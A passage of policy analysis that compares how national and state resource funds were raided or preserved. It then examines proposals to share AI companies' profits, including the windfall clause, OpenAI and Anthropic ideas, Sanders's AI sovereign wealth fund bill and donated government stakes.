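Norway's fund has grown without constitutional protection, but other governments with similar freedom have emptied, redirected or neglected theirs. Chad and Venezuela spent most of what they had saved. Mongolia promised mining income to voters before it had any, and borrowed to pay them. Ireland put most of its pension reserve into failing banks, and Alberta stopped paying into its fund. Texas, New Mexico and Wyoming protect the principal of their funds in their constitutions and have kept it. They also have reliable courts and have faced milder emergencies than Ireland or Chad, so constitutional protection may be only part of the reason.

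### Chad's agreement with the World Bank

In the 1990s a group of oil companies wanted to build a pipeline from Chad, one of the poorest countries in the world, through Cameroon to the sea. They insisted on having a development agency as a partner, which gave the World Bank a say in how Chad would use the income. In 1999 Chad passed a law that assigned 10 per cent of oil royalties and dividends to a Future Generations Fund. It assigned most of the rest to priority sectors such as health, education and transport, and a small share to the region that produced the oil (World Bank 2009, an assessment by the Bank's own evaluators).

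The designers planned for both raids and substitution. The oil companies would pay into an escrow account in London, which would release money to Chad only on agreed terms. A committee that included civil society groups would approve the spending. Officials would compare spending with the budget for the year before the oil income began, to check that the oil money added to existing budgets.

The oil started to flow in 2003, earlier than planned and at much higher prices. In 2005 the government, which faced an armed rebellion, asked the Bank to loosen the law. The Bank wanted to give the rules more time, so on 29 December Chad amended the law without the Bank's agreement. The amendment abolished the Future Generations Fund, released its $36 million to cover the budget deficit, and added security to the list of priorities. A week later the Bank froze the escrow account and suspended about $124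 million in aid, according to Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006).

By then the pipeline was already running. The oil companies temporarily stopped paying into the escrow account at the government's request. One person told the evaluators that "the revenue lockbox turned out to be made of tissue paper". In an interim agreement in 2006, the Bank accepted the end of the fund, and Chad promised to spend 70 per cent of its whole budget on priority sectors. A fuller agreement that July kept the target, but in 2007 those sectors got about 58 per cent, mainly because military spending had risen sharply. The following year the Bank asked for its loans back, and Chad repaid $65.7 million within weeks.

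In 2000 Chad's annual government revenue was about $112 million, so $65.7 million would have been seven months' revenue. By 2008 annual revenue had passed $2 billion, and the same sum was less than two weeks' worth. The Bank could enforce the agreement only while Chad needed its money, and oil revenue ended that need.

The Bank's evaluators concluded that no other design would have worked without a government that wanted it to. They also think Chad spent more on the priority sectors than it would have without the Bank. That seems likely, though they were judging their own institution. The government blames the security situation, and rebels did attack the capital in 2006 and 2008. But the future fund's $36 million was small compared with the new oil income, so abolishing it can't have helped the army much.

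### Venezuela's stabilisation fund

Venezuela set up a fund in 1998 to even out its oil income. Under the original rule, the state would save any oil income above the average of the previous five years, according to Caracas Chronicles' *A Parallel Universe Where FIEM Wasn't Gutted* (2015). If oil had averaged $15 a barrel and the price rose to $25, the state would save the income from the extra $10 and could draw on it when prices fell.

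Hugo Chávez became president in 1999, and his government loosened the deposit rules several times. A law of January 2003 still provided for the stabilisation fund and a second fund to save for later generations. But *The political economy of the budget process*, a paper on Venezuela, finds that the government never fully applied that law. For example, the law required the finance ministry and the central bank to agree on economic policy each year. They signed their first agreement in 2003 and dropped it almost immediately because the economy was doing badly.

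Venezuela's fund held $6.2 billion in 2001. Several withdrawals reduced it to $832 million, according to a Venezuelan report quoted in Backer (2014), and a 2005 change to the law had ended the duty to make deposits. *FIEM Fatale* (2009), a post on the anti-Chávez blog *Caracas Chronicles*, says the government had moved the fund's role to Fonden, a separate and much less transparent spending fund. The blog claimed that by then the old fund couldn't have covered a week of public spending.

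In 2007 voters rejected constitutional changes proposed by Chávez that would have abolished the stabilisation fund. The vote made no practical difference, because the constitution required the fund to exist but didn't require the government to put any particular amount of money into it.

### Mongolia's election promises

Mongolia's parties competed over cash payments in two consecutive elections. In 2004 the Democratic Party promised families 10,000 tugriks (about $8) a month for each child. In 2008 it promised every citizen 1 million tugriks. Its main rival first called this unaffordable, then offered 1.5 million (about $1,280). *Resources-to-Cash* (Yeung and Howes, 2015), a study of the payments, puts the cost of that offer at the equivalent of 65 per cent of the country's GDP. The two parties ended up governing together, and their programme included the larger promise.

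A fall in copper prices delayed the payments, but prices soon recovered and the government signed a deal for a huge copper mine. In November 2009 parliament created the Human Development Fund to save mining income and hand it out. The law set no limit on either, so the government could overspend without changing or breaking it. The payments depended on the parties' promises rather than on mining income.

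In 2011 the fund received about 300 billion tugriks from mining and spent almost 800 billion. The government covered the gap with loans and advance payments from mining companies. In 2012 it took $310 million from a state coal company, which left the company technically insolvent.

The payments reduced poverty while they lasted. Yeung and Howes estimate that 33.7 per cent of Mongolians were poor in 2011, and that 47.1 per cent would have been without the payments. They assume that people spent all the money and worked as much as before, and they don't account for any effect on prices. Inflation was high in those years, and many Mongolians blamed the payments. Public external debt rose from about 31 per cent of GDP in 2010 to 48 per cent in 2012.

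The payments led a large group of people to watch the fund closely, as Jay Hammond had hoped Alaska's dividend would. But Mongolians protested when a payment was late and not when the fund borrowed. Parliament ended the universal payments in 2012. According to the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Mining Lessons From Mongolia's Many Revenue-Sharing Experiments*, when parliament closed the fund a few years later, it passed 1.071 trillion tugriks of debt to a new savings fund for future generations, which didn't clear the debt until 2019.

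Mongolian politicians changed the election law in 2011 and 2019 to ban promises of cash from mining. But the 2019 ban didn't mention dividends, and before the June 2020 election the government announced a payment of up to 96,480 tugriks to citizens who held shares in the state coal company.

Mongolia launched a new sovereign wealth fund in 2024. It held $1.4 billion in October 2025, according to The Star's *Mongolia targets development, transparency with sovereign wealth Chinggis Fund* (2025). Through one part of the fund, the state puts 34 per cent of its mining companies' dividends into individual savings accounts, which citizens can use for health, education and housing. In 2024 this came to 495.6 billion tugriks across nearly 3.6 million accounts, or about 139,000 tugriks each, according to Mongolia's Ministry of Labour and Social Protection's *MNT 131 billion Allocated to Citizens' Individual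 Savings Accounts*. Because the accounts receive a share of dividends that companies have already paid, they can't run up a deficit as the Human Development Fund did. But the government can still borrow elsewhere, and it was already reorganising the fund in 2026, according to Adiya's *Inside Mongolia's Sovereign Wealth Fund Overhaul*.

### Ireland's pension reserve

Ireland's fund had the clearest rules of the five. The *National Pensions Reserve Fund Act, 2000* (Irish Statute Book, 2000) required the government to pay in 1 per cent of gross national product every year until 2055. The government couldn't withdraw any money until 2025, when the fund would start helping to pay for pensions. The fund couldn't buy Irish government bonds or take control of a company. An independent commission managed the investments, but the finance minister owned the fund.

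Official estimates once suggested that Ireland's National Pensions Reserve Fund would reach €140 billion by 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *Sovereign wealth funds back on agenda, but many questions remain*. Then the Irish banking system collapsed. Parliament amended the fund's act so that the minister could direct its investments, and in 2009 and 2010 the government had the fund put €10.7 billion into Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland. A further €10 billion followed, according to *National Pensions Reserve Fund*, a page from the NTMA, the state agency that managed the money. The amended act, which appears in Better Regulation's *Establishment of National Pensions Reserve Fund*, lists the fund's purposes as directed investments, payments to the government and pensions, in that order.

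At the end of 2014 the bank shares were worth €13.1 billion, and the directed part of the fund held €1.9 billion in cash. Together that was €5.7 billion less than the government had put into the banks, before counting any income from the shares. The part the commission still controlled held €7.1 billion. The government then turned the whole fund into the Ireland Strategic Investment Fund, which invests to support the Irish economy. It had also stopped the yearly deposit, which would have been about €1.6 billion in 2014, according to the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2015).

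This was a raid, since rescuing banks has nothing to do with pensions, but the case for it was much better than Walpole's in 1733. Without the reserve, Ireland would have had to borrow another €20.7 billion when lenders were already reluctant. The fund saved money successfully but didn't keep its promise to future pensioners, the reverse of what Patashnik found for US trust funds. Still, having the money ready may have made it easier to rescue the banks instead of making their creditors take more of the losses.

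Ireland started again in 2024 with the Future Ireland Fund. It plans to pay in 0.8 per cent of GDP a year until 2035, but the minister can seek to reduce the payment if public finances deteriorate badly, according to NTMA's *Future Ireland Fund*. A smaller fund, worth about €4.1 billion at the end of 2025, can support government spending in a downturn, according to NTMA's *Future Ireland Funds*. These rules are looser than those of 2000 but may last longer, because the government can respond to a recession without breaking them.

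### How Alberta stopped saving

Alberta, Canada's main oil-producing province, created its Heritage Fund by ordinary law in 1976, the year Alaskans voted for theirs. The government started the fund with C$1.5 billion and each year deposited 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, gas and other non-renewable resources. The fund kept its investment income.

Alberta's government began to take the Heritage Savings Trust Fund's investment income for general spending in 1982, halved the deposits to 15 per cent in 1983, and ended them in 1987, according to the Government of Alberta's *The Evolution of Alberta's Fiscal and Savings Policies, 1976 to Present* (2012). Oil prices had collapsed in 1986. The fund still held C$12.7 billion in 1987, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Alberta Heritage Savings Trust Fund*. But a fund that gets no deposits and keeps none of its income loses about a quarter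 of its purchasing power in ten years if inflation is 3 per cent a year.

None of this was clearly a raid, because the fund's purposes were so broad. The 1976 act set out to save for the future, diversify the economy and improve the quality of life. Three decades later, the Government of Alberta said in its official timeline, *Heritage Fund*, that about C$30 billion of the fund's income had "improved the quality of life". That may be true, since the money paid for ordinary public services. But with an objective this broad, a government could spend all the fund's income, save nothing from its oil, and still meet one of the act's three objectives.

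*Reforming Alberta's Heritage Fund*, from the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, calculates that Alberta deposited C$9.1 billion from 1982 to 2011. It would have deposited C$42.4 billion if it had saved 25 per cent of its resource revenue, as the institute says Alaska's constitution requires. This comparison overstates what Alaska's rule requires, because the rule covers royalties and similar income but not the state's large production taxes. Alberta would also have had to find the other C$33 billion, and borrowing it would have added as much to the province's debt as to the fund.

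In January 2025 the province set a target of C$250 billion by 2050, which it hopes to reach mainly by leaving the fund's income invested. This reverses the 1982 decision, but a later government could undo the change just as easily.

### Three American funds without a dividend

At the 2026 forum on Alaska's fund, Angela Rodell compared it with three others, which Johnston describes. Texas's school fund dates from the nineteenth century and holds more than $65 billion. Each year it can pay out up to 6 per cent of its ten-year average value, all of which goes to public schools. Wyoming's fund holds about $12 billion and pays 5 per cent of its five-year average value into the general budget. New Mexico's largest fund, which dates from 1912, holds $32.6 billion and mainly supports schools.

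None of them pays residents a dividend. Each also uses a single account, so legislators have no separate earnings reserve to argue over as they do in Alaska. Rodell said Wyoming doesn't have Alaska's annual fights, although both states lack an income tax and use their funds to pay for general services.

New Mexico changed its fund's purpose openly. In 2022 voters approved a constitutional amendment that raised the yearly draw from 5 per cent to 6.25 per cent, with the extra money going mainly to early childhood education. The extra 1.25 per cent stops automatically if the fund falls below $17 billion. This is mission drift in the sense that the fund now pays for something new, but the legislature had to persuade voters first, and the amendment stated the new purpose and the cutoff.

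The floor is quite low, since the fund would have to lose almost half its current value before the extra draw stopped. The amendment also fixes the floor in dollars, so after 20 years of 3 per cent inflation it would be worth about $9.4 billion in today's money. A draw of 6.25 per cent is more than most funds can expect to earn after inflation. New Mexico can probably afford it while oil income keeps flowing into the fund, but the floor would do little to prevent a slow decline after that.

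Rodell's comparison doesn't show that the money achieves its purpose. Texas might spend just as much on schools without its fund, for the same reason that lottery profits often add less to school budgets than voters expect. Also, most speakers at the forum were critics of Alaska's dividend who had little reason to look for weaknesses in the alternatives.

### The selection problem

Comparing countries with and without funds can be misleading, because careful governments are more likely to create a fund and to obey its rules. Suppose five governments always save 20 per cent of a windfall and five others save nothing. If only the careful five set up funds, the funds will seem to raise saving by 20 percentage points in a simple comparison, even though they had no effect.

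One way to reduce this problem is to check whether a country's spending changes after it sets up a fund. Four economists at the International Monetary Fund did this in *Stabilization and Savings Funds for Nonrenewable Resources* (2001). They found that spending followed resource income less closely in some countries with funds than in countries without them, but that creating the fund had no identifiable effect on spending. They concluded that governments that were already careful had tended to set up funds.

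Humphreys and Sandbu (2007), in *The Political Economy of Natural Resource Funds*, explain why a fund might have so little effect. A government that expects to lose office has a reason to spend now, because its rivals will control whatever it saves. A fund doesn't remove that reason unless its rules make it harder for either side to spend the money. Humphreys and Sandbu recommend clear limits on withdrawals, shared control and public accounts. Mongolia's parties fit their account well, because each had more to gain from promising the money than from leaving it for the other to promise.

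More recent evidence is somewhat more favourable. *From Volatility to Stability in Expenditure* (Sugawara, 2014) studied 68 resource-rich countries from 1988 to 2012 and found that government spending was 13 per cent less volatile in those with stabilisation funds. The effect is modest, and a government can spend steadily and still save nothing. The result may also partly reflect the kind of government that sets up a fund.

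Studies like these can also understate the effect of a well-run fund. Venezuela had a stabilisation fund on paper for years after it stopped making deposits. If researchers count it as a country with a fund, its spending makes funds look less effective on average. So the average effect of having a fund is probably small, but we can't infer much from it about a fund whose rules the government can't easily avoid.

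### Which safeguards have the best support?

| Fund | Does the constitution protect the principal? | Who was the money for? | What happened to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chad | No | Future generations | The government spent it |
| Venezuela | No, it only requires a fund to exist | The budget in years of low oil prices | The government spent most of it |
| Mongolia (2009 fund) | No | Every citizen | The fund paid out more than it received |
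| Ireland (2000 fund) | No | Pensioners from 2025 | The government put most of it into banks |
| Alberta | No | Broad public purposes | The principal stayed, but deposits stopped |
| Norway | No | Future pension costs and long-term saving, but not earmarked | It is still growing |
| Alaska | Yes | Residents and public services | The principal is intact |
| Texas | Yes | Schools | The principal is intact |
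| New Mexico | Yes | Schools and early childhood | The principal is intact |
| Wyoming | Yes | Public services | The principal is intact |

Constitutional protection of the principal has the best record, with four successes out of four. Of the six funds without it, only Norway's has kept its savings and continued to add to them. But all four successes are in American states with similar laws and courts, so they count as little more than one piece of evidence. They also never faced a choice like Ireland's in 2009. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that constitutional protection preserves money a state has already saved, at least where courts would enforce it. The evidence is weak for countries like Chad, where the government routinely ignored its own financial rules. Venezuela's experience suggests that a constitution should also fix the deposits, as Alaska's does.

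Limits on borrowing come next, because a government saves nothing if it borrows as much as it deposits. Mongolia is the clearest example, and Alberta could have done the same if it had kept making deposits during its deficits. The logic is very strong, but none of these cases shows a borrowing limit protecting a fund by itself. Mongolia's parliament could have relaxed such a limit as easily as it approved the payments.

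Norway is the one strong case for integrating a fund with the budget. Its government can't easily borrow for ordinary spending while the fund grows. Chad's 2006 agreement with the World Bank covered the whole budget instead of just the oil money, but the government missed its target within a year. Integration probably helps a government that wants to save, but there is little evidence that it restrains one that doesn't.

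The evidence is mixed on whether an attentive constituency protects a fund, because much depends on what the constituency wants. Mongolians defended their monthly payments, which were draining the fund. Ireland's future pensioners had a stake in the savings themselves, but most were still working and had no payment to lose in 2009. School boards and teachers in Texas may be a better constituency, since they receive money every year and expect to need it for decades. That is plausible, but nobody has tested whether their influence mattered separately from the state's constitution.

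Of the safeguards, disclosure has the least evidence that it works on its own. Chad had an oversight committee, an international advisory group and regular visits from donors, so people knew when the government broke the agreement. Ireland took money from its fund publicly and with parliament's approval. Venezuela's move to a less transparent fund suggests that secrecy makes overspending easier. Voters need to know whether the government has followed a rule in order to enforce it, but they also need a way to act on what they learn. New Mexico's voters could have rejected the larger draw in 2022, while Chadians had no comparable way to save their Future Generations Fund.

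## What do AI windfall and dividend proposals promise, and what do they leave undecided?

Every dollar Texas's school fund pays out goes to public schools. No leading proposal for sharing AI profits is that specific. Some describe in detail how a fund would get its money, but leave the spending to a later legislature or an institution not yet designed. Others describe who would receive the money but not who would provide it. Senator Bernie Sanders's 38-page bill is the most detailed proposal, but it covers what the money is for in a single sentence.

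### The windfall clause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that AI firms could promise to share with all of humanity any profits above some very high level, such as a trillion dollars a year. He thought the promise would cost a firm almost nothing, because any one firm was so unlikely to earn that much.

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) outlined a contract based on this idea. A firm would sign it voluntarily and owe money only if its profits became very large compared with world output. They suggest treating profits above 1 per cent of world output as a windfall, and they found no firm in history that had earned so much. They think firms might sign to attract staff who care about how AI is used, or to reduce the risk that governments tax or nationalise them.

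Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets, so each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket. In one example, a firm earns $5 trillion before tax in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this bracket ($ billion) | Amount owed ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 268 | 0 |
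| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 2,412 | 24 |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 2,320 | 464 |
| Above 10% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 5,000 | 488 |

The firm would owe $488 billion, or just under 10 per cent of its profit. It would always keep part of each extra dollar it earned, so it would have no reason to hold its profits down. The 1 per cent rate is mainly meant to give firms practice at paying, and the organisation handing out the money practice at distributing it, before the sums became enormous.

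The clause could raise very little even from the world's most profitable firm. If world output is $120 trillion, roughly today's level, the 1 per cent rate starts at a profit of $120 billion and the 20 per cent rate at $1.2 trillion. A firm with a profit of $600 billion would owe only $4.8 billion.

The firm would sign its contract with a "distributor", which would receive the money and pass it on. O'Keefe and colleagues don't name a distributor, but they want it to use the money effectively, answer to somebody, have public legitimacy and be acceptable to the firms. Their options include electing the people who run it, giving international organisations some influence over it, and letting individuals challenge its decisions in court. They describe the goals of the distribution as "under-defined and open to debate".

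The proposals give several reasons for sharing the money, and these point to different recipients. If the aim is to support people who lose their jobs to AI, many recipients may be office workers in rich countries, whereas people in the poorest countries have a better claim if the aim is to reduce inequality. O'Keefe and colleagues lean towards a global system but leave open whether each country or each person should get an equal share.

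That choice would greatly affect how much each person gets. Among 10 billion people, $488 billion comes to about $49 each. If the money were instead divided equally among about 190 countries, each country would get roughly $2.6 billion, which is more than $250,000 per person in a country of 10,000 people but less than $2 per person in India.

### From the American Equity Fund to the Public Wealth Fund

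Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a more definite proposal in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Companies above a certain value would pay a yearly tax of 2.5 per cent of their market value, in shares, to an American Equity Fund. Landowners would pay a cash tax of 2.5 per cent of their land's value. Every adult citizen would get a yearly distribution of cash and shares to use as they liked. Altman estimated that each adult might get about $13,500 a year within a decade. He also suggested a constitutional amendment to limit the tax rate, so that voters couldn't keep raising their own payments.

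Altman's fund had a clear purpose, and the recipients would have decided how to spend the money. In April, OpenAI published a much less definite proposal, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), whose ideas it describes as "intentionally early and exploratory". According to The Next Web (2026), the 13-page paper also proposes taxes on automated labour and trials of a 32-hour working week.

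The same paper proposes a Public Wealth Fund, and Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* quotes the main passage. Policymakers and AI companies would work out together how to provide the initial money. The fund could then invest in AI companies and the many other firms that use AI, and its returns "could be distributed directly to citizens".

Spreading the investments is sensible, because nobody knows which companies will profit most from AI. If competition keeps the price of AI low, the gains may go to the hospitals, banks and retailers that use it, and a fund that owned only AI developers would miss them. But the proposal uses the word "could", so a government that paid citizens nothing and spent all the returns on defence would not contradict it.

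Some of the missing detail may come in 2027, when OpenAI expects results from 14 research grants it awarded in August 2026. *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced the grants, which total $1 million plus credits for using OpenAI's models. One project will compare public wealth funds with other ways of spreading ownership, such as employee shares and pension funds. Another grant will fund working groups run by the Windfall Trust, which studies economic policy for AI.

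### Anthropic's ideas and individual accounts

In *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among its policy ideas for the most disruptive scenarios, with dramatic job losses and rising inequality. A government would use its stakes both to influence the AI industry and to spread the industry's profits. Anthropic also described a related British proposal by Emma Casey, Emma Rockall and Helena Roy for an "AI Bond" to finance investment in AI and share the returns more evenly across the country.

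Anthropic collected these ideas from outside experts and noted that they weren't necessarily its own positions. Sanders's bill lists a wealth fund as something Anthropic "has proposed", which overstates the company's support.

In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) mentions AI wealth funds only as one possibility if unemployment rises above its historical peaks, and adds that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that situation. For now, it recommends expanding the investment accounts that the US government already opens for newborns. It would extend them to young adults starting work and people in the jobs most exposed to AI, and eventually to everyone of working age. People could use the money for retraining, moving house and other costs of changing jobs.

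Anthropic suggests that shares in AI companies could help fund the accounts, but doesn't specify how many shares, or whether companies would give or sell them. It also accepts that the accounts would grow too slowly to help anyone who loses a job soon.

Cannon (2026) makes a similar proposal for adults in *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*. The existing accounts, known as Trump Accounts, start with $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028. Cannon, a technology investor who advised the Obama White House, would put $1,000 or $5,000 for each adult into an index of technology shares. The owners could cash out their gains periodically, perhaps every couple of years.

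Giving $1,000 to every adult would cost about $270 billion, or $190 billion if the programme left out households with more than $500,000 of wealth. Cannon also suggests a cheaper version for people in industries where unemployment has risen to one and a half times its ten-year average. A trial giving a million people $5,000 each would cost $5 billion. The money might come from the federal government, the states, or philanthropists who have made fortunes from AI, and Cannon expects much debate over the source.

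In Cannon's example, $5,000 invested ten years ago would have gained about $28,600, because the Nasdaq-100 index returned 21 per cent a year. She acknowledges that returns that high may not continue. At 7 per cent a year, the gain would be about $4,800.

Individual accounts let each owner decide how to spend the money. But someone still has to fund them, and the accounts can't pay for things people use together, such as hospitals or public transport.

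### How Sanders's bill would collect the stock

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would tax any company with more than $200 million of yearly sales from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or large AI models (those that took at least 10^25 calculations to train). The tax would therefore cover chipmakers as well as model developers.

A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days. Amazon, for example, would have to split its AI data centres from its online shop, and the public would get a stake only in the AI part.

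The company would pay in shares instead of cash. The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank that opposes the bill, points out that these must be newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 and give them to the Treasury. The existing owners would keep their 100 shares, but would own only half of the company.

Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* calls this a one-time tax, but the bill would also tax any shares the company issued later, including shares for its employees. A company that gave its staff 10 new shares would have to give the Treasury another 10. This would stop companies from diluting the public's half, but it would make raising money more expensive for them. If investors put $10 billion of new money into a company, its value would rise by about $10 billion. Because the fund owned half the company, it would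 gain about $5 billion without investing anything, and existing private shareholders would lose about the same amount.

### Who would control the fund?

The shares would go into a new trust fund in the Treasury. The fund would hold company stock, while most federal trust funds hold government securities. An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund, vote its shares and appoint company directors.

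The president would appoint the seven commissioners for five-year terms, with the Senate's approval. The Senate majority leader would supply the candidates for four seats, and the Speaker of the House those for the other three. Both lead the majority in their chamber, though Sanders's summary describes their lists as bipartisan. For five of the seats, they would first have to consult the senior committee members from both parties. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party, and the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

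One commissioner would need to have managed a large public or institutional fund. Four others would have experience in AI or privacy, or represent labour or public safety. None could own shares in an AI company while serving, or work for one within five years of leaving.

The commission would have to promote five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition between AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill doesn't rank them. Earning the highest return isn't one of them, although the dividend depends on the value of the shares.

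If the commission's directors persuaded a company to cancel a product that they considered unsafe but that would have added $20 billion to the company's value, the fund's half would be worth $10 billion less and its 5 per cent payout would be $500 million a year lower. The bill would protect the directors from lawsuits over such a decision, even where it "conflicts with the financial interests of the company". Sanders clearly wants this, since he has argued that the public must be able to slow AI down. But the fund would then have two purposes, controlling AI companies and making money from them, and the commission would have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

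With half the votes, the commission could block a shareholder resolution but not pass one alone. It would also have to avoid coordinating competing companies while owning half of each. It would publish its votes every three months, so outsiders could at least look for signs of coordination.

### What would the fund pay for?

Congress, not the commission, would decide how to spend the payout, under a single sentence in the bill. The money is for "direct payments to the American people" and for giving everyone a decent standard of living, which includes health care, education, housing and a healthy environment. The bill doesn't set the size or frequency of the payments, define who counts as "the American people", or divide the money between payments and services.

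The initial payments that Sanders's office describes would use the whole payout. Five per cent of the estimated $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million people, which would leave nothing for health care or housing until the fund grew. If Congress split the money equally between payments and services, each person would get only about $500.

Even the full amount isn't guaranteed, because the bill only authorises Congress to appropriate up to 5 per cent, less administrative costs. Congress would have to vote for the money each year and could choose to spend less. It would also have to rely on a forecast, because the payout for a fiscal year depends on the fund's average month-end value in that same year, which nobody would know until the year was over. Alaska bases its payout on five earlier years instead.

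A one-year average also does little to smooth the payments. If AI shares fell by half, the payment would fall from about $1,000 to about $500 after a full year at the lower prices. Sanders's office argues that the companies would bear such losses, not the federal government. That is right in that the government wouldn't have paid for the shares. But the fund would own half of each company, so it would take half of any loss, and people who had come to rely on the payment would receive less.

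The bill also doesn't explain how the fund would get the cash. It provides only that no payout may "require the sale" of shares, which is narrower than the ban on selling stock that Roll Call reported. If the commission didn't sell any shares, the cash would have to come from company dividends. Other shareholders would own half the stock and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year for the fund to get its $350 billion. Many fast-growing companies pay small dividends or none, because they prefer to invest the money.

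The commission could use its votes to press for higher dividends, which would leave the companies less to invest, or it could sell some shares each year, which would gradually reduce the public's half. Either might be reasonable, but the resulting funds would be very different after twenty years.

Sanders introduced the bill in a Congress controlled by Republicans, where it was unlikely to pass. It will lapse when that Congress ends in early January, so he would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control the House, but some of them may not vote for a bill that takes half the stock of the country's largest companies.

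### Donated stakes and the White House talks

The Trump administration has discussed a much smaller, voluntary version. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported in early June that Trump planned to meet AI companies about giving Americans a share in them, though there was no legal mechanism for this. *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* (Free Press Journal) reported that OpenAI had been talking to White House officials for more than a year about donating between 1 and 5 per cent of its stock.

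Companies would donate the shares, so the government wouldn't have to spend money to set up the fund. But it would probably still need permission from Congress to hold the shares, or would have to use a separate entity linked to the government, Fortune (2026) reports.

In July the Financial Times reported that Altman had discussed a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* values this at about $42.6 billion, using OpenAI's March valuation. OpenAI executives reportedly suggested that Anthropic, Google and Meta could give similar stakes, but there was no sign that those companies had agreed. CNBC reported that the administration and Anthropic hadn't discussed the idea.

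A fund of $42.6 billion that paid out 5 per cent a year would distribute about $2.1 billion, or roughly $6 for each American. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5 per cent of its stock, the fund would be worth about $700 billion by his office's valuation, and the same payout rate would give each American about $100 a year. A donated fund might give the public a small stake in AI's success, but it would have to grow much larger to replace anyone's wages.

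*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) notes that even a small stake could create a conflict of interest, because the government also regulates these companies. A safety rule that cut OpenAI's value by 10 per cent would reduce the value of a 5 per cent government stake by about $4.3 billion. This is a small sum for the federal government, but the loss would matter more if voters were receiving the dividends.

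The government has also been acquiring shares in other companies. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counted stakes in 40 companies in November and described them as attempts to gain control, with no plan to sell. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* named Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, as a possible next purchase. On 1 December, Charles (2026), in *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It*, reported that Trump was considering a stake and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned against it.

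Owning these shares doesn't commit the government to paying anyone a dividend, or the next government to using them in the same way. Progressives are already considering how they could use such stakes for their own goals after the 2028 election, according to *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026).

### What do voters support?

In a June survey of 1,690 American adults by Verasight, 69 per cent supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public wealth fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). When people were told that Sanders backed the plan, support was still 64 per cent (Diamant, 2026, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows*), and 48 per cent among Republicans, according to Verasight. Support was highest among adults under 30, at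 81 per cent.

These numbers are striking for such a radical idea, and they suggest that it appeals to many people who don't usually agree with Sanders. But most people have probably not thought much about AI wealth funds, so the wording of the question may have affected their answers, as Stanciuc also notes. Someone who first hears about layoffs might answer differently from someone who first hears about their pension fund losing half its AI shares.

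Support for taking the stock also doesn't show what people want to do with the money. One supporter might want a $1,000 cheque and another cheaper health care, and they would disagree only when Congress had to divide the same $350 billion. Even a popular fund can fail in Congress, as Carter's energy trust fund did in 1980.

### Stated purposes and open questions

| Proposal | Who pays, and in what form | Stated purpose | Left undecided |
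|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause (2020) | AI firms that sign, in cash | Benefit humanity broadly | Who distributes the money, and how countries and people share it |
| American Equity Fund (2021) | Large companies in shares, landowners in cash | Yearly payments to every adult citizen | Which companies are large enough to pay |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund (2026) | Not settled | A stake in AI growth for every citizen | How much companies contribute, and whether citizens receive cash |
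| Anthropic's expanded accounts (2026) | Government, and possibly AI companies in shares | Savings to help people through job changes | How much each person gets, and how the accounts obtain shares |
| Sanders's bill (2026) | AI companies, in new shares | Direct payments and a decent standard of living | How to divide the money, where the cash comes from, and which of the five goals comes first |
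| Donated stakes (2026) | AI companies that agree, in shares | Share AI's gains with the public | The size of the stakes, who holds them, and who receives the returns |
| Innovation Accounts (2026) | Governments or philanthropists, in cash | A stake in technology shares for adults | Who provides the money, and who qualifies |

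## Can an AI company's pledge be changed before the money arrives?

An AI company's pledge can change before the money arrives. In 2019 OpenAI promised to limit its investors' returns and give anything above the limit to its nonprofit, but in 2025 it replaced that promise with an ordinary shareholding for the nonprofit. It's less clear whether the nonprofit lost out, because it gave up a claim that might have been worth trillions if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable, but immediately got a stake worth about $130 billion.

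### Cheap to make, costly to keep

A company that promises to share enormous profits will probably never earn them. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the cost of such a promise by supposing that a firm in 2019 has a 1 per cent chance of owing $488 billion, a figure from their windfall schedule, every year from 2060 onwards. After discounting future payments by 10 per cent a year, they put the cost at $649 million, which is only about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

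The cost of the promise rises steeply as the profits get closer. If the firm's chance of earning them had grown to 50 per cent by 2050, the same method would put the cost at about $850 billion, and the firm would have a very good reason to try to get out of the promise.

A legislature faces the same temptation and can repeal its law. A company can't lawfully cancel a contract on its own, so its promise is stronger in this respect. But legislators have to vote in public and face elections. A company and the organisation due to receive its money could renegotiate in private, and the people the money was meant for might have no say.

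### Who could enforce a pledge?

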